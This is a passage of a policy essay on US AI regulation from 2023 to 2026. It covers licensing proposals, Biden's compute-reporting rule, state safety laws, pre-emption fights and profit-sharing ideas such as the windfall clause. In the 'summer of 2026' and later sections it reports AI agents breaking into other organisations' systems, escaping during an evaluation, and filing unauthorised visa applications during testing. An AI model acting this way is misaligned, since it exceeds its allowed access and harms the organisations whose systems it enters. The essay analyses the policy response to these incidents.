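A company can normally release a model unless a law forbids it, but under federal licensing it would need permission first. Sam Altman of OpenAI recommended a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, and Microsoft supported the idea. CSET's executive director told a House committee in June that the country might need a new body to license AI software.

That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a law. It would have worked roughly like this:

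1. Developers of powerful general-purpose models, or of models for risky uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body.
2. The body would audit companies that applied for licences, as Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* explains.
3. Developers would have to run risk-management programmes to qualify.
4. The body would enforce the rules, and people could also bring their own lawsuits, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023).

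The outline did not define "powerful". DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) quotes its wording as "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)". The developer of a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 could not have known whether it needed a licence. Within two years many models had matched GPT-4, including some that anyone could download.

Opponents argued that licences would protect large companies from smaller rivals, and Altman's support made this easy to believe. The senators could have answered much of the objection with a high threshold that exempted almost everyone, but they had not written one. The suspicion has lasted, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that in 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned companies against using safety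 to lobby for rules that give them a "moat".

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), but Congress never enacted one. The 2025 turn cannot explain why the idea stalled, because Democrats held the White House and the Senate at the time and Hawley, a prominent Republican, supported it. The missing definition and the Republican majority in the House are more likely reasons. Congress has also not passed a narrower bill that the two senators introduced in September 2025, which would require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before release.

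### Compulsory reporting was nearly finished

Biden's reporting requirement was in much better shape. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the chip export controls, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. It set out this procedure:

1. Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau about any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months.
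2. It would also report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ calculations per second, if the connections between its machines were fast enough.
3. The bureau would ask about the training, the security of the model weights and the results of safety tests. These included tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or copy itself.
4. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven more for any follow-up questions.
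5. It could stop filing after seven consecutive quarters with nothing to report.

A cluster at the reporting limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10²⁶ calculations in less than 12 days. Officials would therefore have learned which companies could carry out a very large training run as well as which ones planned to, but the rule gave them no power to stop one.

The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's time. The time required was therefore a weak objection. A better one is Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, that a size threshold misses smaller dangerous models. The bureau planned to update the threshold as the technology changed, but it would still have depended on companies to describe their own tests honestly.

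The requirement's legal basis was weaker than its drafting. The Defense Production Act exists to keep the military supplied, so the bureau had to argue that weapons makers would soon rely on advanced models and that the government needed to know whether those models were safe and secure. The argument was plausible, but Congress had never voted for the requirement.

The bureau had sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, and the public could comment on the permanent rule until October. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to share test results, as Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) reported. According to IAPP, the proposed rulemaking halted the same day. Three days later Trump signed an order (Federal Register, 2025) that told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

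This failure counts against two of the other explanations, fit with security agencies and ease of measurement. An export-control office sponsored the rule as a national-security measure, and the rule had a numerical trigger, but it still disappeared when the president changed. Both features may still help a proposal get started.

### What the states kept

California's SB 53 took over part of this role in 2025 by making company safety policies binding. It also requires large developers to release a report with each new frontier model and to tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois went further with SB 315, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles the state out for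 requiring safety audits.

These laws require companies to disclose information but not to get permission. They also lack most of the early warning in Biden's rule, because companies mainly report when they release a model or when something goes wrong, rather than up to six months before training. But they keep the rule's computing threshold. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and bills in Utah and Congress have used the same figure.

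Republicans tried to use federal law to override state AI laws, which is called pre-emption. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband funds.

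Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president cannot abolish state laws. He may be right, but the pressure on Colorado had an effect before any court could decide. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state rewrote its AI Act in May 2026 while the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI were suing over it. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

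In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the technology industry asked him to veto it.

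The case for a single national rule is reasonable. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says conflicting requirements are hardest on small companies. His group estimates that pre-empting state rules would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. That figure deserves little weight, since $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use. A stronger objection is that until 2026 Congress had mostly considered removing state rules without putting much in their place.

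### The summer of 2026

Washington then faced a new problem: AI agents were breaking into organisations' systems. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that its system had also accessed four other services. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems, and that Meta admitted one of its models had hacked another company. In 2023 officials had worried mainly about what AI might do later, but these incidents had already happened and had victims.

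The companies' public position also changed. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Altman and Musk supported him. But nobody had drafted the antitrust waiver that Muehlhauser suggested in 2023, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to pace development.

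Trump answered with a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to supervise the results. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

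The accord's promises on auditors and boards go further than Biden's 2023 commitments. But it has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". It says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time". A company that found the audits embarrassing could stop them without breaking any law, unless it had made the same promise to a state.

In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the opposite, a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to an AP article in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Individuals who broke the law could face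 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve an offending company.

The approval requirement is a much stricter version of the 2023 licensing idea and has some of the same problems with definitions. The bill's summary covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured systems. If meeting any one of these were enough, the ban might cover models already in use. Supporters could reply that the law should stop models that break into other companies' computers, but the voters and legislators they need may be thinking of systems further in the future.

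### October to December

Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report, or until about 1 February 2027. Clayton soon said the group was considering compulsory incident reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that he was responding partly to Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter also covers whether the law should require companies to disclose security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Trump's own administration was therefore studying part of the duty less than two years after he cancelled it in 2025.

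Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced a more detailed version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require developers above the 10²⁶ threshold to hire independent auditors, assess risks and report incidents. The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike a licensing requirement, the bill would let developers proceed until an official intervened.

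The bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier draft from the same two representatives would have pre-empted state laws for three years. That draft drew a letter of opposition from 203 state legislators. Fiefia said at a December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

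The midterms then weakened the case for compromise. In exit polls, more than half of voters said they gave AI and data centres heavy weight in choosing candidates, and Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published changes that would make the federal rules a floor, leaving stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

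Other members had bills that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, or let hacking victims sue the companies behind AI agents. But members had not agreed on who in Congress should lead. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

Democrats also cannot override a Trump veto without Republican votes. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

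### Did timing decide the outcomes or delay them?

| Proposal | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Governments founded institutes | Kept, under new names | US agreed voluntary tests before release |
| Compulsory reporting | Partly in force | Cancelled federally; adopted in California | Under study in the White House; in a House bill |
| Federal licensing | Outline only | Narrower testing bill | Returned in the Sanders–Casar bill |
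| Safeguards against AI-enabled power grabs | A few grants | First detailed report | Company rules, but no agency |
| Near-miss damages | Worked out by one scholar | No law | No law |

Political timing explains the fate of compulsory reporting well. The rule advanced under a sympathetic president, disappeared under a hostile one, and became respectable again after a run of accidents. Timing explains very little about near-miss damages or safeguards against power grabs, which had no public home whether the politics were favourable or not. The most detailed work on AI-enabled coups appeared in April 2025, when the politics in Washington were least favourable. Timing also doesn't explain why evaluations kept their home through a change of government that should have threatened it.

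In Kingdon's terms, 2023 was probably never a real window for licensing, because the proposal was unfinished. But that explanation could excuse almost any failure after the fact. It is fairer to define the signs of readiness in advance, such as a full legal text, a measurable threshold and a named office to do the work. Biden's reporting rule had all three, while the licensing outline had a vague test and an office that did not exist. SB 1047 also had a full text and a threshold, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, so a finished proposal can still fail in a year when people are paying attention.

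Even where timing only delayed a proposal, the delay may have mattered. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no federal rule had required the company to tell the government about the model or its test results. It is hard to say how much Biden's rule would have helped, since it covered training runs and safety tests, and the agents escaped during an evaluation. Officials might have known what the model could do without knowing that its test environment was insecure.

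The new Congress will be a better test than 2023 of whether licensing failed because of bad timing, since its members will start with draft laws on reporting, audits, emergency orders and federal approval. If they pass reporting requirements but never bring federal approval to a vote, bad timing will no longer be a good explanation.

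## Were these proposals overlooked or rightly set aside?

With better timing, some of these proposals might have found an institutional home, but that doesn't mean researchers should have spent more time on them. In 2018 Dafoe's group at Oxford had almost a dozen people, so moving four of them onto profit-sharing, coups and treaties would have taken about a third of the group away from its other work.

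### The case for setting them aside

Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the field was still trying to identify the "most important and tractable problems" and recruit people to work on them. When a field has few researchers, they probably achieve the most by working on decisions that somebody is about to make. Britain's AI taskforce, set up in 2023, needed people who could test models and who could expect officials to use their results, while no government was waiting for anyone to design an inspection treaty that year.

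Plans made far in advance may also fit the technology badly. David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. This dilemma is usually a reason to act early, but also to distrust early designs.

The windfall clause's illustrative brackets depend on a guess that one company will dominate AI. Suppose AI brings in annual profits of 4% of world output, or $4.68 trillion. If one company earned all of it, it would owe about $713 billion. If five companies earned equal shares, none would reach the 20% bracket, and together they would owe only about $41 billion. Altman cited the arrival of strong competitors as his reason for dropping OpenAI's profit cap. A later draft of the clause could have accounted for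 competition by counting the whole industry's profits, but nobody wrote one.

CSET advises policymakers who have not settled on a design to start with the assumptions that several proposals share and to keep their later choices open. For example, training officials to understand AI would help under almost any plan, whereas a schedule of profit brackets would help only if governments or companies chose the plan that uses it.

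Other professions were already working on some of the same problems. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected nine groups of policy ideas, many of them from economists and tax specialists. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, had studied taxes on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. David Gamage, a tax expert, had proposed ways to stop companies from moving their profits to tax havens. An AI governance researcher would have needed years to learn what these specialists already knew, or what constitutional lawyers knew about the more familiar ways a president can abuse power.

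A weak campaign can also discredit a good idea. Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours warned in 2018 that a poor early project can damage a young field's reputation. The full report on *The Windfall Clause* considers a similar risk, that critics would see a company's signature as a boast about its future size and dismiss it as "hype and bluster". O'Keefe and colleagues replied that directors would sign only if they thought a windfall unlikely, so signing suggests modest expectations. That is logical, but they accepted that the public might not see it that way. In 2020, asking a start-up to pledge part of a trillion-dollar profit could have made AI governance seem far-fetched.

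### The case that they were overlooked

Many of the field's funders and advisers compare problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford, turned this test into a formula, and 80,000 Hours adopted a version of it:

Good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

- Importance is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
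- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the resources.

In 2024, the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for work on power concentration. Another $400,000 would have increased that by 10%, but would have increased the £100 million for Britain's AI taskforce by only about 0.3%. On these figures, work on power concentration was about thirty times as neglected, so an extra dollar would have done more good there than on the taskforce's evaluations, unless evaluations were more than thirty times as high on importance and tractability combined.

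Evaluations might have scored that high, because a government was ready to use the results. The formula works best when each percentage increase in resources achieves about as much as the last, but some projects achieve nothing until they reach a minimum size. A subject may also be neglected because capable people tried it and gave up. Dafoe advised listeners against searching for the "most-neglected problem", because the field was too unsure which problems mattered. He suggested they study the whole field and choose something that suited their skills and interests.

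But Dafoe also argued for "a portfolio of policy investments", in which any large risk that people cannot confidently rule out gets some attention. That would have required somebody to keep working on each structural proposal after the first paper, though not a large programme. Nobody did this for the windfall clause.

Waiting can also make an agreement harder to reach. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people choose fairer rules when they do not know what position they will occupy. In a practical version of this argument, O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies and the public to negotiate while conditions were "calm", before some people were much richer and others resentful. They also thought a signed clause could reassure the public even if no company ever earned a windfall.

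Institutions take time to build, as the IAEA's early years showed, and a government that starts building one after an emergency has to manage without it in the meantime.

Perhaps the best-known defence of early policy work is the economist Milton Friedman's 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, which argued that real change follows a crisis and that what people then do depends on the ideas already available. Interest in AI policy rose quickly in 2023, and the best-known proposal was a six-month pause with no plan for enforcing it. A finished draft would not have guaranteed a better outcome, but it would have given legislators a text to adopt. Someone drafting a contract from the windfall brackets might also have noticed the problem with five companies.

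Muehlhauser's example of the programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons shows that research can shape a law. But that research began as the Soviet Union was breaking up, so the example better supports having experts ready at the right moment than designing institutions decades ahead.

### Did the windfall research reach Washington?

Proposals to share AI profits are a good test of whether earlier work influences later decisions, because politicians and companies took up the subject six years after the main report appeared. There is little sign that they used the report.

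The findings at the start of U.S. Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* cite the Texas school fund of 1845, Alaska's oil fund, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk, but not the windfall clause. A summary of the bill, published under the same title, says "This is not an original idea" and credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk.

The bill's credit to Anthropic is questionable. It says the company "has proposed" a sovereign wealth fund and quotes a phrase from its 2025 post. But that post was a collection of ideas that Anthropic said did not necessarily represent its own positions, and part of the phrase was already a quotation from somebody else. A bill may credit an idea to the best-known organisation that repeated it, so the lack of a citation is only weak evidence that the 2020 report had no influence.

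The idea may also have spread through personal connections. O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, which had helped to fund the report. OpenAI mentioned no earlier research when it announced its policy ideas in 2026, but someone there probably remembered the clause. Anthropic's post drew on work by Sam Manning, a researcher at GovAI, which grew out of the Oxford centre that published the windfall report. These connections make indirect influence plausible but don't establish it.

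Sanders could easily have written his bill without the 2020 report. The Congressional Research Service linked the 2026 proposals to ideas such as "universal basic income", a "universal grant of basic capital" and "citizens' equity". These ideas have a long history outside AI governance. In *The Stakeholder Society* (1999), for instance, the law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed giving young American adults $80,000 each, funded by a wealth tax.

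Sanders also makes a different moral argument for the bill, that companies built AI on other people's work. In 2023, *Democratising AI* had given a similar reason for sharing profits. O'Keefe and colleagues relied mainly on the dangers of mass unemployment and extreme inequality, though they also said that the public had subsidised AI through education and basic research.

Several features of the windfall clause do have counterparts in 2026:

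| Feature in 2020 | Closest counterpart in 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary gift from AI companies | The stake OpenAI discussed with the Trump administration | Companies would give shares now, not profits later |
| Payment in non-voting shares, as an option | The Sanders bill's tax in shares | The government would get the votes |
| Rates set in advance that rise in an extreme case | A House bill to tax AI companies | Unemployment would trigger the increase |
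| Threshold tied to world output | None | The Sanders bill uses $200 million in annual AI sales |

The House bill comes closest to the clause's logic. Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced it in the summer of 2026. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that companies would pay either 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever was greater. The rates would rise as unemployment increased above 5%. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

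Like the windfall clause, this tax fixes the terms before anybody knows how bad things will get. But it responds to harm to workers, while the clause responds to one company's success. If AI companies made enormous profits and most people kept their jobs, the clause would require much larger payments but the tax would not. The reverse would be true if unemployment rose while the companies were losing money.

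The Sanders bill does appear to use one idea from AI governance research, the computing threshold. It defines AI services partly by the computing power used to train a model, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and requires the Treasury to adjust that figure every year. The EU's AI Act uses the same number to identify the most capable general-purpose models. Researchers had promoted computing thresholds for years, and by 2026 legislators could copy one from an existing law, but nobody had written a windfall clause for them to copy.

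Political events probably mattered more than research. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) links the new interest in AI wealth to a wave of hostility towards the industry, including an attack on Altman's home in April, and to worries about three very large stock market listings.

The 2019 conference version of *The Windfall Clause* aimed "to stimulate thought and debate", not to offer a complete solution. It did so among researchers, but its influence on companies is harder to see. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* made recommendations for three levels of unemployment, and called the most extreme one "novel economic territory". For that case it suggested new taxes, basic income, wealth funds and ways of sharing equity, though the 2020 report on the Windfall Clause had already discussed much of this.

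Anthropic also committed $200 million to research on economic policy. If other funders follow, the sharing of AI gains will no longer be neglected, and one more economist working on it will add much less than a lawyer working on the clause would have in 2020.

### Four questions about each proposal

Hindsight can make the early decisions look worse than they were. O'Keefe and colleagues could cite only a chance of more than 25% that human-level AI would arrive within three decades, so a researcher in 2020 could reasonably have expected plenty of time. The many ideas that nobody missed are also easy to forget. The Legal Priorities Project's 2023 review found 47 proposals for international institutions alone. Giving each one a team as expensive as CAIP, the Washington lobbying group, would have cost about $75 million a year, roughly three-quarters of Open Philanthropy's annual AI governance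 giving as Green-Lowe later estimated it.

As of 2026, no company has earned a windfall and nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup. This does not show that preparing for either would have been a waste, because both were always unlikely in any given year.

| Proposal | How important did it look at the time? | Could work then have changed anything? | Was someone else doing it? | Did delay have an identifiable cost? |
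|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Huge stakes, low probability | Yes, while signing was cheap | Economists studied taxes, but almost nobody worked on the contract | Anthropic had no model contract for its fund |
| Safeguards against AI-enabled power grabs | Severe but distant | Probably, in company policies and military purchasing | Lawyers studied familiar abuses of power, but not hidden loyalties in AI | Anthropic had to defend its limits alone |
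| Near-miss damages | High to its author, but few others had considered it | Perhaps, in state bills | Others studied ordinary liability and insurance | A serious near miss passed without a test |
| International inspection agency | High among researchers | Little on a treaty, more on verification | Safety institutes worked on common tests | Verification tools were less ready |

One way to tell whether a proposal was bad, too early or simply without an owner is to imagine that it had been given five capable people and three years of funding. If it would still have done harm or failed to meet its own goals, it was a bad proposal. If it would still have needed something that didn't exist, such as another government's consent, it came too early. If the five people could have made real progress, the proposal lacked an owner.

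No one took responsibility for the windfall clause. Five people could have written the contract, corrected the brackets and asked every leading company to sign or explain its refusal. The delay has cost little money so far, since no AI company's profits have come near the 20% bracket. The greater loss was the chance to ask companies for the promise when they had less to give up by making it.

A model contract might also have helped in October 2026, when Anthropic announced a fund but no outsider seemed able to enforce the promise. The company may have preferred it that way. OpenAI's profit cap shows that a company's early promise can disappear when investors object, so even if companies had signed the clause in 2020, it would have needed better remedies than that year's report provided.

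The proposed treaty to create an inspection agency was premature because it needed the consent of the United States and China, which no team of five could have obtained. Such a team could, however, have worked on Belfield's methods for checking how companies use their chips, which any later agreement would need. No one was responsible for that part of the proposal.

Near-miss damages are harder to judge. Weil published the idea only in 2024, so nobody has had long to act on it. A small team could have drafted bills for several states and asked insurers what they would charge, but it could not have changed the Supreme Court's guidance on punitive damages. If judges refuse to allow awards as large as his formula requires, Weil's version will be a bad proposal in the United States, however sensible its economics are. The break-in at Hugging Face might have shown whether a court could estimate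 the risk, but no legislature had created the rule by then.

Safeguards against AI-enabled power grabs are the proposals most likely to have been overlooked. A team of five could have turned Dafoe's 2018 warning about autonomous weapons into model rules for buying military AI. Before the 2024 election, members of both parties would also have had more reason to support limits on presidential power, because they didn't yet know who would win.

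Congress might have rejected the model rules, and the Pentagon might have found ways around them. But the rules would have addressed what the military should be allowed to do with AI, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was largely about that question.
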